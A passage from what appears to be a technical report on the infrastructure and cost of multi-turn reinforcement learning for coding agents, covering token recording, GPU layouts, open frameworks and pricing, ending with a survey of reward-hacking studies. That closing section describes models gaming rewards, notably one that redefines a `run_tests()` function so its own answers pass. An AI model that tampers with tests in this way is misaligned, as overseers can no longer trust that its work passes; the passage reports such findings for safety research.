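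The weight update depends on the ratio of the output's probability under the current weights to its probability when the generator produced it. Before any update, this ratio should be 1. Here it would be 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.02. The trainer would compute the update as if the model had changed enormously, and would adjust the probability of a token that the model never generated.

Harnesses also rewrite the conversation history between model calls. Claude Code replaces a long history with a summary, and other harnesses may change the format of an earlier tool call, so a transcript saved at the end no longer matches the context the model had when it generated each token.

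The remedy is to record the tokens where the harness calls the model. In slime's coding example, Claude Code connects to a small server that imitates Anthropic's. The server forwards each request to the model in training and saves the input tokens, the output tokens and their probabilities. The trainer uses these saved tokens instead of converting the text back into tokens. If a later request matches only part of an earlier output, slime keeps the matching part as context but doesn't train on that turn.

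LEGO-RL, by Du and colleagues, takes a similar approach and works with unmodified versions of three harnesses. It compares each request with the previous one, message by message. It matches tool calls by identifier and function name, so they still match if the format of their arguments changes. If it can't match part of the history reliably, it excludes that part from training.

Some models, such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, use only some of their parameters for each token. The generator and the trainer can select different parameters for the same token, so LEGO-RL also records the generator's selection and reuses it in training. The generator's and trainer's probabilities had a correlation above 0.99. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.8 to 9.4 points, depending on the harness, but that gain came from the whole training run, and exact recording may account for little of it.

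Claude Code can start helpers, called sub-agents, for part of a task. slime trains on the sub-agents' text, while LEGO-RL leaves it out. slime also splits an episode wherever Claude Code has summarized the history, and divides the reward equally among the parts. If each of the 64 episodes in the running example split into four parts, the trainer would receive 256 samples, and each part of a successful episode would receive a reward of 0.25.

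To test the recording, a team can have the trainer recalculate the probabilities for one batch before the first update, using the generator's weights. The results should nearly equal the saved probabilities.

### Three layouts

Frameworks also differ in where they run the generator, the trainer and the episodes.

| Layout | Hardware it assumes | What stands idle | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
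| Everything on the same GPUs | One server, or several that switch jobs together | Most GPUs while the last episodes finish, and the sandboxes during the update | Both jobs have to fit in the same GPU memory |
| Separate generator and trainer | At least two GPUs, with a fast connection between them | Whichever side is faster | Weight transfers, stale episodes and a poor division of GPUs |
| Episodes run by a separate service | GPUs for both jobs, plus processors for the service | The faster side, and sandboxes waiting for the model | Network connections and one more program to maintain |

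#### Everything on the same GPUs

LiveRL builds on the framework verl and uses one server with eight GPUs, Claude Code and a single launch script. LiveRL's *Scaling Up* recommends this layout as the cheapest way to start and advises against using several machines until one is too small, because they need extra networking and supervision.

The layout's limit is that extra GPUs stop helping once the slowest episodes determine the length of a step. In verl's *Recipe* for asynchronous training, engineers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 400 steps:

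| GPUs | Same GPUs, synchronous | Half for each job, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 89 h | 33 h |
| 64 | 42 h | 22 h |
| 128 | 41 h | 17 h |

Doubling the shared GPUs from 64 to 128 saved less than an hour, and 32 separate GPUs finished sooner than 128 shared ones. Part of the gain came from asynchronous training rather than the layout. With 128 separate GPUs but no stale responses, the run took 26 hours.

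These runs had no sandboxes. The result also may not apply to a single server, because dividing only eight GPUs may leave the trainer too little memory for the model.

#### Separate generator and trainer

prime-rl uses this layout even on one server. By default it gives one GPU to each job, and Prime Intellect's *Scaling* shows how to give six of eight GPUs to the generator and two to the trainer. This is the same division as in the asynchronous version of the running example.

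verl reports how much of the time each side is idle, which tells a team where to move GPUs. It also requires the data to divide evenly among the GPUs, so not every division is possible.

Another way to reduce waiting is to let the batch size vary. AgentRL (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, lets the trainer take however many episodes are ready, within a set range. It limits the length of the queue and empties it at every step so that episodes don't become too stale. A central controller manages the containers for all the tasks through one common interface.

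AgentRL also deliberately keeps some inference servers on older weights and switches between old and new versions of the model within an episode to encourage varied actions. A team that wants every episode to come from a single version would have to turn this off.

#### How long new weights take to arrive

When the two sides are on different machines, each update has to cross the network. Gao and colleagues measured this for RollArt with ordinary network software (TCP) on 200-gigabit Ethernet, and with RDMA, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory, on 400-gigabit InfiniBand:

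| Model | Size of weights | TCP, 200 gigabits per second | RDMA, 400 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15 GB | 6.9 s | 5.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 28 GB | 14.4 s | 5.8 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 GB | 29.6 s | 9.4 s |

With one transfer per step, the faster network would save about 2 minutes over 100 steps for the 8B model and 34 minutes for the 32B model. Even the slowest transfer takes only about 4% of a 12-minute step, so weight transfer alone rarely justifies paying for a faster network. A faster network matters more when the trainer spans several servers, because its GPUs exchange data throughout the update.

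Neither network came close to its rated speed. The 32B transfer over Ethernet averaged about 16 gigabits per second, so a cheaper 25-gigabit connection might be nearly as fast. At 10 gigabits per second, the same transfer would take at least 49 seconds.

RollArt handles each update as follows:

1. Wait until the trainer has a full batch.
2. Stop accepting new generation requests, but keep the unfinished episodes.
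3. Load the latest weights onto the inference servers.
4. Accept requests again, and process the text of the unfinished episodes with the new weights.
5. Train on the batch while those episodes continue.

The fourth step can take longer than the transfer. If 64 unfinished episodes had 30,000 tokens each, the GPUs would have to reprocess about 1.9 million tokens after every update.

#### Episodes run by a separate service

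In most frameworks, the code that runs the episodes is part of the training program, so changing the trainer can mean rewriting that code. Zhang and colleagues built ProRL Agent to avoid this. The trainer sends a task over the network and gets back a trajectory and a reward. The trainer can also add inference servers during the run and cancel episodes that have become too stale.

The service has separate groups of workers for setting up sandboxes, running the agent and grading, so a long test suite doesn't occupy a worker that could be starting another episode. A developer can add a new kind of task by writing one function for each stage, without changing the training code. Each stage has its own error handler, so the trainer gets a usable reply even when an episode fails.

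This design suits a lab that runs several trainers or changes them often. A lab with one trainer and one kind of task gets less from it, but still has to maintain the service and its connections.

RollArt divides the work further. It trains on one type of GPU, generates text on two, runs sandboxes on a Kubernetes cluster and sends judge requests to a serverless platform. In tests by Gao and colleagues, its steps were 2.05 times as fast as a synchronous system's, but only 1.35 times as fast as a simpler asynchronous system's. The asynchronous system must therefore have been about 1.5 times as fast as the synchronous one, and a small lab can get that speedup without RollArt's range of hardware or its 60,000 lines of code.

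If the sandboxes are on separate machines, those machines should be close to the GPUs. Gao and colleagues report that each exchange between them transfers at most a few megabytes, but that a single episode can need hundreds or thousands of exchanges. At 50 milliseconds each, 1,000 exchanges add 50 seconds to the episode.

### Eight open frameworks

Several of these frameworks leave the sandbox to an add-on or to the user. verl's *Agentic RL Training* starts with an 8-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* shows how to turn a Python function into a tool, but a coding run also needs a sandbox. Uni-Agent's *Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an add-on that gives each episode its own sandbox, with an example run of up to 100 turns.

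AReaL keeps the agent, sandboxes and grading for its coding example in a separate repository. Tunix is Google's library for training on TPUs, the company's AI chips. Users connect their environment by writing functions that start it, carry out an action and close it.

For larger systems, NeMo RL's *Set Up Clusters* covers Kubernetes and Slurm, the program many universities use to share a computing cluster. NVIDIA combines NeMo RL with NeMo Gym, which runs the episodes.

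The rows for SkyRL and ROLL come from a comparison by Du and colleagues. The other rows come from the projects' documentation and their users' reports. A dash means these sources don't give the information.

| Framework | Smallest documented set-up | Asynchronous training | Sandboxes | Kubernetes or Slurm | Multi-turn example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 8 GPUs, with LiveRL | Yes | Modal or veFaaS, with Uni-Agent | Neither on one server | Yes, with Uni-Agent |
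| slime | 64 GPUs for the coding example | Yes | Services compatible with E2B | Neither for training | Yes, but without tasks or images |
| prime-rl | 2 GPUs, or 1 for debugging | Yes, by default | Prime Sandboxes | Slurm for several servers | Yes, coding on 5 servers |
| SkyRL | – | Yes | Yes, type not stated | – | – |
| AReaL | – | Yes | In a separate repository | – | Yes, coding |
| ROLL | – | Yes | ROCK, its own sandbox manager | – | – |
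| NeMo RL with NeMo Gym | 8 GPUs for NeMo RL | Yes | Apptainer | Either, on a cluster | Yes, coding |
| Tunix | – | Yes | Supplied by the user | – | Yes, games and coding |

A feature list is weak evidence of reliability. Polar is listed in the same comparison as supporting unmodified harnesses, exact tokens, asynchronous training and sandboxes, but the team that kept the reproduction log stopped using it after repeated faults.

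Comparisons also go out of date. In 2025, Zhang, Liu and colleagues listed verl as lacking multi-turn and fully asynchronous training, but verl now has both. In May 2026, Prime Intellect listed a Kubernetes guide for prime-rl, but the current prime-rl scaling guide describes only Slurm for starting runs on several servers. A team should therefore use the same version of its framework throughout a study.

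### Users' experience with prime-rl, slime and Modal

The most detailed user report comes from Chen and colleagues, who had help from the developers of all three. They found prime-rl easy to configure and praised its collection of ready-made environments, but found it harder to install. Its package manager, uv, kept removing a library they needed, and they spent a lot of time compiling and reinstalling that library.

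prime-rl also assumes that a Slurm cluster runs jobs directly on its machines rather than in containers. When the versions of some GPU libraries didn't match, the team thought that containers would have made the problem easier to solve. The error messages from Prime Sandboxes were hard to interpret, although the software could have detected many of the causes before the run.

The team could easily add its own code for episodes, rewards and logging to slime. But slime's documentation concentrates on the shared-GPU layout, and the team learned mostly by trial and error how the asynchronous modes differ. Modal's documentation was clear, and its sandboxes worked well in small numbers. After the trouble with the account limit, the team asked for better tools for monitoring the sandboxes.

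### What slime's coding example leaves out

slime's coding example has the same batch size as the running example, but a new user can't simply launch it. *slime coding_agent_rl* (2026), one user's notes on setting it up, lists three missing parts:

- **Training data.** slime defines a file format but supplies no tasks. Converting a public dataset such as SWE-Gym takes about 30 to 50 lines of code.
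- **Public task images.** The only image named in the documentation is in a private registry. The user has to put images of several gigabytes each where the sandbox service can download them, which the notes describe as the real work.
- **A sandbox service.** The example needs E2B or a service that accepts the same commands. To use Docker or Modal, the team has to rewrite the functions that start a sandbox, run a command in it, and read and write its files.

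The harness runs inside the sandbox and has to reach the model on the GPU server. Blocking all outbound traffic would stop every episode, so the team has to allow traffic to the model server's address only. With a hosted sandbox service, that address must also be reachable from outside the team's network, and the team should restrict who can use it.

The default settings need checking too. For example, slime starts at most six sandboxes at once. If each sandbox took 10 seconds to start, the last of 64 episodes would begin 100 seconds after the first.

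The official script uses 64 GPUs, mainly for speed. The notes suggest that eight would be enough with a context of about 32,000 tokens instead of 96,000, and 16 episodes per step instead of 64. Their author had not tested this or run a real episode yet, but had installed the agent software on a computer without a GPU, where it passed its 21 tests.

### Staff time as part of the price

None of these accounts includes the number of hours the set-up took. Chen and colleagues mention "a lot of time" for one library, and the slime notes give lines of code. A planner therefore has to estimate the hours and compare them with the GPU time that a better framework would save.

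In the running example, asynchronous training cut the estimated GPU cost of 100 steps from $1,320 to $480. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, the $840 saved pays for about eight hours of work. A framework that takes an extra week to set up adds $4,000 in salary, which would take about five such runs to recover. For a single run, a slower framework that already works is usually cheaper.

A slow set-up costs more when the team is renting GPUs. At $3 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server costs $960 for a 40-hour working week, or about $4,000 if it stays on day and night. The team can do much of the preparation before renting the server. The task check and the harness's connection to its sandbox don't require a large GPU server. prime-rl can run on one GPU for debugging, and it can run the trainer for a few steps on made-up data to measure speed and memory use.

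### Which framework for which hardware

A team should start with a framework that already has a working example using the team's harness and type of sandbox. If several frameworks have one, the team can choose among them based on its hardware.

On one server, the simplest choice is verl with LiveRL, using the same GPUs to generate episodes and train the model. If the profile shows that slow episodes leave the GPUs idle and the team needs to keep those episodes, the next thing to try is prime-rl with six GPUs for generation and two for training, provided the model can be trained on two.

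On a shared Slurm cluster, the choice of software usually depends on what users are permitted to run. If the cluster forbids Docker, NeMo RL with NeMo Gym is the safest starting point. NVIDIA runs its sandboxes with Apptainer, the current name for Singularity, because nothing else worked inside the containers that its own clusters use. ProRL Agent, which is now part of NeMo Gym, can run without administrator rights. Zhang and colleagues list SkyRL's agent software as unable to do so. prime-rl also works with Slurm, but it needs a shared file system and a cluster that allows connections to the sandbox service.

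On a cloud cluster, using separate GPUs for generation and training makes sense once the run needs more than one server. slime suits a team that wants to train with Claude Code and can supply the missing parts. Dressage, an Alibaba extension listed on slime's project page, supports running the sandboxes on Kubernetes. A team that prefers a hosted service such as Modal can use verl with Uni-Agent instead. A separate episode service is worth adding when several projects need to share sandboxes.

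## Pricing a whole run

Once a team has a profile and a framework, it can estimate the bill before renting the full set of GPUs. The team pays for sandbox time, and slow commands, tests and sandbox starts also make it rent the GPUs for longer.

### The cost formula

The total cost of a run is

C = g · G · (T₀ + S · t) + p · (w + q) · N / (1 − d) + b · B + x · X + U

where

- g is the price of one GPU-hour and G is the number of GPUs
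- T₀ is the number of hours that the GPUs spend on set-up, S is the number of steps and t is the length of a step in hours
- p is the price of one sandbox-second
- w is the average number of seconds that an episode's work sandbox is open, and q is the same for its grading sandboxes
- N is the number of episodes the trainer uses, and d is the share of started episodes that fail or that the trainer discards
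- B is the amount of stored data in GB-months, and b is the price per GB-month
- X is the amount of transferred data in GB, and x is the price per GB
- U is the set-up cost apart from GPUs, such as checking tasks, subscriptions and staff time

For a sandbox with v vCPUs and m GiB of memory, the price per second, p, is v times the price of a vCPU-second plus m times the price of a GiB-second.

The step length t has to be measured by profiling, because it already includes delays from sandboxes, tests and replacement episodes. If the trainer discards 60% of episodes, as in one of the SemiAnalysis runs, the sandbox term grows by a factor of 2.5. The GPU term also grows, unless the generator had unused capacity.

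### The June 2026 estimate for slime's recipe

*slime coding_agent_rl* estimates the cost of the recipe behind the running example on its full hardware. The run would train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 64 H100 GPUs for 100 steps of 64 episodes each. The cost was estimated without carrying out the run, so the step length is a guess based on the 30-minute limit for each attempt.

The estimate assumes that the run takes 33 to 50 hours, or 20 to 30 minutes per step, at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Each sandbox has 4 vCPUs and 8 GiB of memory, and an episode uses 520 to 2,400 seconds of sandbox time, including grading. Recomputing the costs from these inputs gives:

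| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 33 h | 40 h | 50 h |
| GPU cost | $5,280 | $6,400 | $8,000 |
| Sandbox time per episode | 520 s | 1,140 s | 2,400 s |
| Sandbox cost | $306 | $671 | $1,413 |
| Sandbox cost as a share of GPU cost | 6% | 10% | 18% |

The sandbox costs match the published range of $300 to $1,400. The published GPU range is $5,000 to $10,000, but the stated hours and price give at most $8,000. A GPU cost of $10,000 may still be realistic. If at least one episode in every step took the full 30 minutes, plus 10 minutes for grading, the run would last 67 hours and the GPUs would cost about $10,700, not counting time for weight updates.

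### GPU prices

An hourly price of $2.50 was low for a rented GPU. SemiAnalysis's market index for the H100 was $2.82 in March 2026. In autumn 2026, Modal and Daytona both charged $3.95 on demand. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H100 at $4.50, and the cloud provider Lambda lists a cluster of 64 at $5.85 per GPU-hour.

| H100 price | Per GPU-hour | 64 GPUs for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Daytona, preemptible | $2.27 | $5,811 |
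| The June estimate | $2.50 | $6,400 |
| SemiAnalysis index, March 2026 | $2.82 | $7,219 |
| Modal and Daytona, on demand | $3.95 | $10,112 |
| Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $11,520 |
| Lambda, 64-GPU cluster | $5.85 | $14,976 |

The last row understates what a single run would cost, because Lambda's shortest term is two weeks. Renting 64 GPUs for that long costs about $126,000, so the offer only suits a team with many runs. Modal's standard plans allow at most 50 GPUs at once, so a run on 64 needs a custom contract. A provider that lists a price per GPU may not be able to supply 64 GPUs with a fast network between them.

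The provider can take preemptible GPUs back at any time, which would end any unfinished episodes and force the team to restart from a checkpoint. At Daytona's prices, a preemptible run could take up to 1.74 times as long as an on-demand run before it cost more. Nebius advertises preemptible H100s from $0.79, but that price can change every 15 minutes.

### Sandbox prices

According to E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?*, the company charges $0.0504 per vCPU-hour and $0.0162 per GiB-hour, the same rates as in June. Daytona charges the same for both. Novita AI's *Pricing* gives lower rates, and Northflank, another sandbox provider, listed the lowest of the group in May 2026. For sandboxes of 4 vCPUs and 8 GiB, the 6,400 episodes would cost:

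| Provider | Per sandbox-hour | 520 s per episode | 1,140 s | 2,400 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northflank | $0.133 | $123 | $270 | $569 |
| Novita AI | $0.233 | $216 | $473 | $995 |
| E2B and Daytona | $0.331 | $306 | $671 | $1,413 |
| Modal, if fully used | $0.476 | $440 | $965 | $2,031 |

The billing method can matter more than the rate. E2B charges for the processors and memory a sandbox has, whether or not it uses them. Modal charges sandboxes three times its ordinary processor and memory rates, but advertises that customers pay only for what they use. If the sandboxes used the same small share of their processors and memory as Amazon's did, the middle column would fall from $965 to about $68. A team that reserves memory to prevent crashes would probably pay for the reservation, so its bill would fall between the two. Vercel charges for processor time only while a program is using it,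 but for memory throughout.

E2B does not charge for paused sandboxes. Since sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model, pausing them between commands could cut much of the bill. Pausing is worthwhile only if each wait is long compared with the time needed to pause and resume.

Hosted services also have fixed charges and quotas. E2B's free plan allows only 20 simultaneous sandboxes. Its *Billing & limits* lists a plan with 100 for $150 a month, and 500 more for another $500. The running example can reach 128 sandboxes when every episode is in grading, so it might need both. Daytona requires a deposit of $2,000 a month for a quota of 500 vCPUs and 1,000 GB of memory. The deposit pays for later use and carries over, but a team needs the cash in advance.

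### The whole bill

The example below applies the formula to the middle case at autumn 2026 prices, with H100s at $3.95, E2B's sandboxes, and Modal's storage and transfer prices. It assumes that one episode in ten fails and must be replaced, that replacing it doesn't lengthen the step, and that no task repeats.

| Term | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs during training | 64 for 40 hours | $10,112 |
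| GPUs during set-up | 64 for 8 hours | $2,022 |
| Sandboxes | 7,111 episodes at 1,140 s | $746 |
| Sandbox subscription | 600 simultaneous sandboxes | $650 |
| Storage | 2,000 GB of images and 1,120 GB of checkpoints for a month | $262 |
| Data transfer | each image sent once | $75 |
| Task checks | 800 tasks at 0.1 sandbox-hours | $26 |
| Staff | 40 hours at $100 | $4,000 |
| Total | | $17,893 |

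The set-up and staff hours are guesses and the easiest items to get wrong. Each day of renting the full cluster while someone fixes an installation costs $6,067, which is more than the sandboxes, storage and transfer combined.

Data transfer is cheap only if the images stay cached. If each of the 14,222 sandboxes downloaded its own 2.5 GB image at the same $0.04 per GiB, the downloads would cost about $1,320, nearly twice as much as the sandboxes. At Vercel's rate of $0.15 per GB for sandbox transfers, they would cost about $5,300. The text exchanged between the harness and the model adds at most a few dollars.

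### Why Amazon's share is lower

Yan and colleagues put sandbox costs at 1.7 to 4.0% of GPU costs in three production campaigns, compared with 10% in the middle case of the June estimate. In both, the share is sandbox-hours per GPU-hour, multiplied by the price of a sandbox-hour and divided by the price of a GPU-hour.

| | June estimate for slime | Amazon's campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox-hours per GPU-hour | 0.79 | 3.30–3.75 |
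| Price of a sandbox-hour | $0.331 | $0.099 or $0.198 |
| Price of a GPU-hour | $2.50 (H100) | $20.08 (B200) |
| Sandbox cost as a share of GPU cost | 10% | 1.6–3.7% |

Test re-runs and evaluations add 2 to 7% to Amazon's sandbox cost, which gives the published range. The two sandbox prices come from dividing a machine's $4.75 hourly price by its processors or by its memory. Memory runs out first on these machines, so the real price would be about $0.23 and the share 3.7 to 4.2%. The upper end of the range is therefore the better estimate.

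The difference in GPU prices accounts for more than the whole gap. Amazon's GPUs cost eight times as much per hour in the calculation, which makes any sandbox bill small by comparison. The hosted sandboxes in the June estimate also cost 1.7 times as much per hour as Amazon's for the same amount of memory, partly because they have twice as many processors. With 2 vCPUs, E2B's price would fall from $0.331 to $0.230 per hour.

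The number of sandboxes per GPU has the opposite effect. Amazon's 16-GPU runs typically had 64 episodes in progress, or four per GPU, while slime's recipe has at most one per GPU. Amazon's episodes were much shorter, probably averaging around four minutes, but new ones kept starting. In slime's recipe, sandboxes close as their episodes finish, and the GPUs wait for the last episode to finish.

Amazon's figure uses the public list price of its own cloud in one region. Modal and Daytona rent out B200s for $6.25 an hour, which would make Amazon's share about 5 to 13% if nothing else changed. With H100s at $3.95 an hour, the slime share falls to 7%. The two estimates then overlap, and a small lab that rents at market prices should expect a share in roughly that range rather than 2%.

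### GPU time that neither percentage includes

The low sandbox share understates what the environments cost, because both estimates compare the direct sandbox bill with the full GPU bill. Some of the GPU bill pays for time the GPUs spend waiting for an environment to start, run a command, finish its tests or recover from a failure.

In the Amazon campaign with up to two test suites per patch, the trainer had half of the GPUs. If those GPUs sat idle during waits, waiting for tests accounted for about 19% of the GPU bill and waiting for grading sandboxes about 3.4%. The 19% alone is at least four times the sandbox bill. Removing both waits would save less than their combined share, since the trainer might then wait for something else.

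Failures add to these costs. Yan and colleagues estimate upper limits on the GPU time lost in ten incidents. By these estimates, the four incidents within the campaigns wasted 324 to 473 of 21,407 GPU-hours, or 1.5 to 2.2%, which would cost about as much as the lower estimate of the sandbox bill. Across all the team's work, including stress tests, eight incidents in creating or reaching sandboxes wasted up to 4,158 GPU-hours, worth $83,000 at list price. The team never established the cause of three of these eight.

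#### A step that takes 20% longer

In the middle case, a step takes 24 minutes. If slow environments lengthened each step by 20%, to just under 29 minutes, the GPU bill would rise by $2,022 at $3.95 per hour, three times the entire $671 sandbox bill. At the June price of $2.50, it would rise by $1,280, nearly twice the sandbox bill. The sandbox bill would rise by at most $170, if all 64 sandboxes stayed open for the extra time.

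Lengthening each step by 6.6%, or 96 seconds, costs as much as all the sandboxes. slime's default limit on simultaneous sandbox starts could delay the last episode by about 100 seconds. If that episode is also the slowest, the delay would add about $700 to the cost of the run.

The same calculation shows when it pays to spend more on sandboxes. Doubling the processors and memory of every sandbox would cost another $671, so it would pay for itself if it shortened the average step by more than 96 seconds. Switching from E2B to the cheapest sandbox provider would save about $400 on sandboxes, but would raise the total cost of the run if it made each step a minute longer.

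### Changing one factor at a time

The next table starts from the middle case, with H100s at $3.95 and E2B's sandbox prices, and changes one thing in each row. It leaves out set-up, storage, subscriptions and staff.

| Change | GPUs | Environments | Environments as a share of GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,112 | $671 | 7% |
| Smaller model on 8 GPUs, same step length | $1,264 | $671 | 53% |
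| 10 more minutes of commands per episode | $14,325 | $1,025 | 7% |
| Browsers, in sandboxes twice as large | $10,112 | $1,342 | 13% |
| Windows desktops | $10,112 | $958–1,367 | 9–14% |
| 20 paid calls per episode at 1 cent each | $10,112 | $1,951 | 19% |
| An H100 in every sandbox | $10,112 | at least $8,005 | at least 79% |
| Owned GPUs at $1.07 per hour | $2,739 | $671 | 25% |

Model size has the largest effect on the total cost. A small model needs fewer GPUs but the same sandboxes, so the total falls by more than 80% while the sandboxes' share of it rises from 7% to 53%.

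Longer commands mostly raise the GPU bill. In this synchronous run, the extra 10 minutes add $4,213 in GPU time and $353 in sandbox time. Asynchronous training would reduce the added GPU cost.

A browser in a Linux sandbox costs only the price of its processors and memory. For Windows, Daytona lists $0.0858 per vCPU-hour. The desktop row gives a range because it is unclear whether that rate replaces the ordinary processor price or is added to it. Desktops would need to be much larger, or stay open much longer, to cost about as much as 64 GPUs.

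Search engines and hosted models charge per call, so their cost grows with the number of turns. The price of 1 cent per call is an assumption. In the middle case, the GPUs cost $1.58 per episode, and 20 calls would match that at about 8 cents each. With the small model on eight GPUs, the GPUs cost $0.20 per episode, which 20 calls match at 1 cent each. A slow service also leaves the GPUs idle. On 64 GPUs, each extra minute per step adds $421 to the cost of the run, so a delay of three minutes per step costs about as much as the calls.

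The row with an H100 in every sandbox would apply to a task such as writing GPU code. Most of the cost in that row would be for GPUs that sit idle while the model writes. A shared pool of GPUs that runs each finished program for a few seconds would cost far less.

For owned hardware, the table uses a price of $300,000 for an eight-GPU server that runs constantly for four years. That comes to $1.07 per GPU-hour before electricity, cooling and staff. If the server is busy 27% of the time, the price per useful hour rises to $3.95, the same as renting. Idle GPUs don't add to an owner's bill as they do to a renter's, but they can't do other work while they wait.

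### When environments cost more than GPUs

The sandboxes cost more than the GPUs when the average number of open sandboxes per GPU, times the price of a sandbox-hour, is higher than the price of a GPU-hour. With 4 vCPUs and 8 GiB per sandbox, the break-even points are:

| GPU at Daytona's prices | Per hour | Sandboxes at E2B's price | Sandboxes at Northflank's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, on demand | $3.95 | 12 | 30 |
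| H100, preemptible | $2.27 | 7 | 17 |
| RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, on demand | $0.99 | 3 | 7 |

slime's recipe on 64 GPUs never has more than two per GPU. The smaller version of the running example comes much closer. There, eight GPUs at $3 an hour served episodes that lasted 11.25 minutes on average. With half a minute of grading, the 6,400 episodes use about 1,250 sandbox-hours, or $415 at E2B. That is 31% of the $1,320 GPU bill for synchronous training. Asynchronous training cuts the GPU bill to $480 but leaves the sandbox time unchanged, so the share rises to 86%.

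A team can often avoid the separate sandbox bill, though, because GPU servers come with their own processors and memory. Nebius includes 16 vCPUs and 200 GB of memory with each H100, or 1,024 vCPUs and 12,800 GB for 64 of them. Even 128 sandboxes of the size in the June estimate would need only half of those processors and less than a tenth of the memory. The training software also needs a share, and the team has to manage the sandboxes itself. If managing them takes more than about seven hours of staff time at $100 an hour, the hosted service is cheaper for a single run.

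The environments are most likely to cost more than the GPUs when a small model learns tasks that need large sandboxes. Compiling big programs, for example, might take 8 vCPUs and 16 GiB of memory per sandbox, and the eight-GPU server couldn't hold all the sandboxes at that size. Running all the episodes at E2B would then cost about $830, compared with $480 for the GPUs, even if the larger programs took no longer to run.

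## What small labs can train for safety research

Researchers who want to know how training makes a model misbehave usually need an open-weight model, because they have to change the reward, save the model at several points and inspect it. They also need several runs to compare. One run on eight GPUs can cost a few hundred dollars, and getting it to work can cost several thousand in staff time. A small lab should therefore first check whether it can answer its question without multi-turn training.

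### Which questions need several turns

Some misbehaviour can only appear when a model acts over several turns. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model edits video with tools and gets rewards for good intermediate steps as well as for the result. After 30 updates, the reward for steps was still rising while the reward for results fell. The model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before finishing the edit.

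The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists other examples from agents, such as calling a search tool and ignoring the results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that multi-turn training mainly improves recovery from errors and persistence on long tasks, rather than uniformly improving each action. A study of whether an agent tries a second exploit after the first one fails would therefore need multi-turn training.

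For other questions, multi-turn training adds little. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model on single replies and then in whole conversations with a simulated user. The model exploited the reward in some of the same ways in both settings, for example by stacking several questions in one reply.

Supervised training on transcripts can be enough to study what follows from cheating. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that cheated on their tests to see whether the model would misbehave elsewhere. Because the researchers put the cheating in the data, this method can't show how a reward leads a model to cheat.

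Some questions can be studied without training a model. For example, a researcher writing for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, ran OpenAI's o3 repeatedly on a task where the evaluation group METR had seen frequent cheating, and checked whether changing the prompt affected the cheating.

| Research question | Least expensive suitable method |
|---|---|
| Does an existing model exploit a flawed test? | Run it on the task without training |
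| How does a model that has learned to cheat differ internally? | Study released checkpoints |
| Does cheating on code lead to other misbehaviour? | Supervised training on transcripts, or single-turn reinforcement learning |
| Does penalizing detected cheating prevent it? | Single-turn reinforcement learning |
| Does learning to use a tool weaken refusals? | Multi-turn training with a local or simulated tool |
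| Does an agent learn to tamper with tests in a live repository? | Multi-turn training in sandboxes |

### What five studies trained

Few published safety studies have used multi-turn reinforcement learning on open-weight models. The table compares five safety studies that used reinforcement learning on such models: Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026); Aria Wong's *Steering RL Training*; Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*; EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*; and Yang, Padarha and colleagues' *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025). A dash means the study's main text doesn't give the information.

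| Study | Models | Turns | Environment | GPUs and time per run | Main finding | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | Llama 3.2 1B, and 3B in one test | 1 | Writing tasks with a hidden reward | GPUs –, 30 min | Even rare shortcuts grow | Environment |
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | 1 | Programming problems with replaceable tests | 4 H200s, 3 h | Penalties can stop cheating | Code and environment |
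| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Apparently 1 | Contest problems with three loopholes | – | Frequent cheating, inconsistent spread | Environments and checkpoints, but not training code |
| EleutherAI | Qwen3 8B and 14B | 1, or several with feedback | About 750 problems, 26 kinds of exploit | – | Cheating grew very slowly | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B to 32B, Llama 3.2 3B | Several | Questions with a search tool | – | Search training weakens safety | Code |

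Of the five studies, only the search study is mainly multi-turn, and its tool needs no container. None of them trained an agent to repair a live code repository, a task that needs task images, sandboxes and long test suites. Only one study reports both the number of GPUs and the time per run.

#### A hidden word and replaceable tests

Prime Intellect's experiment is the smallest. The model writes a short text under visible rules, such as using no commas, and gets a hidden reward for a word that the prompt never mentions. The total reward is

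(1 − w) · visible reward + w · hidden reward

where w is the weight of the hidden part. In a related test with stories about a forest, "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of the untrained model's stories, and in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 47.7% after 100 steps.

The difficulty of the visible task also affected how quickly the hidden word spread. The word reached half of the texts after 38 steps when the model could almost never satisfy all the rules, and after 77 steps when the rules were moderately difficult.

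One run cost $0.64, but a team may not get that price again. Sacra's company profile *Prime Intellect* reports that the company's shared service for training small add-on weights no longer accepts new runs.

*Steering RL Training* uses a loophole closer to a real programming mistake. Each problem's prompt mentions `run_tests()`, the function that checks the answer. If the model defines a function with the same name, its version replaces the real one. Before RL training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers passed only their own tests, and another 14% were correct but also replaced the function.

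The study then compared ways to prevent this, with three runs of each. A penalty lowers the reward of any answer that a monitor flags, and screening leaves flagged answers out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept cheating near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%.

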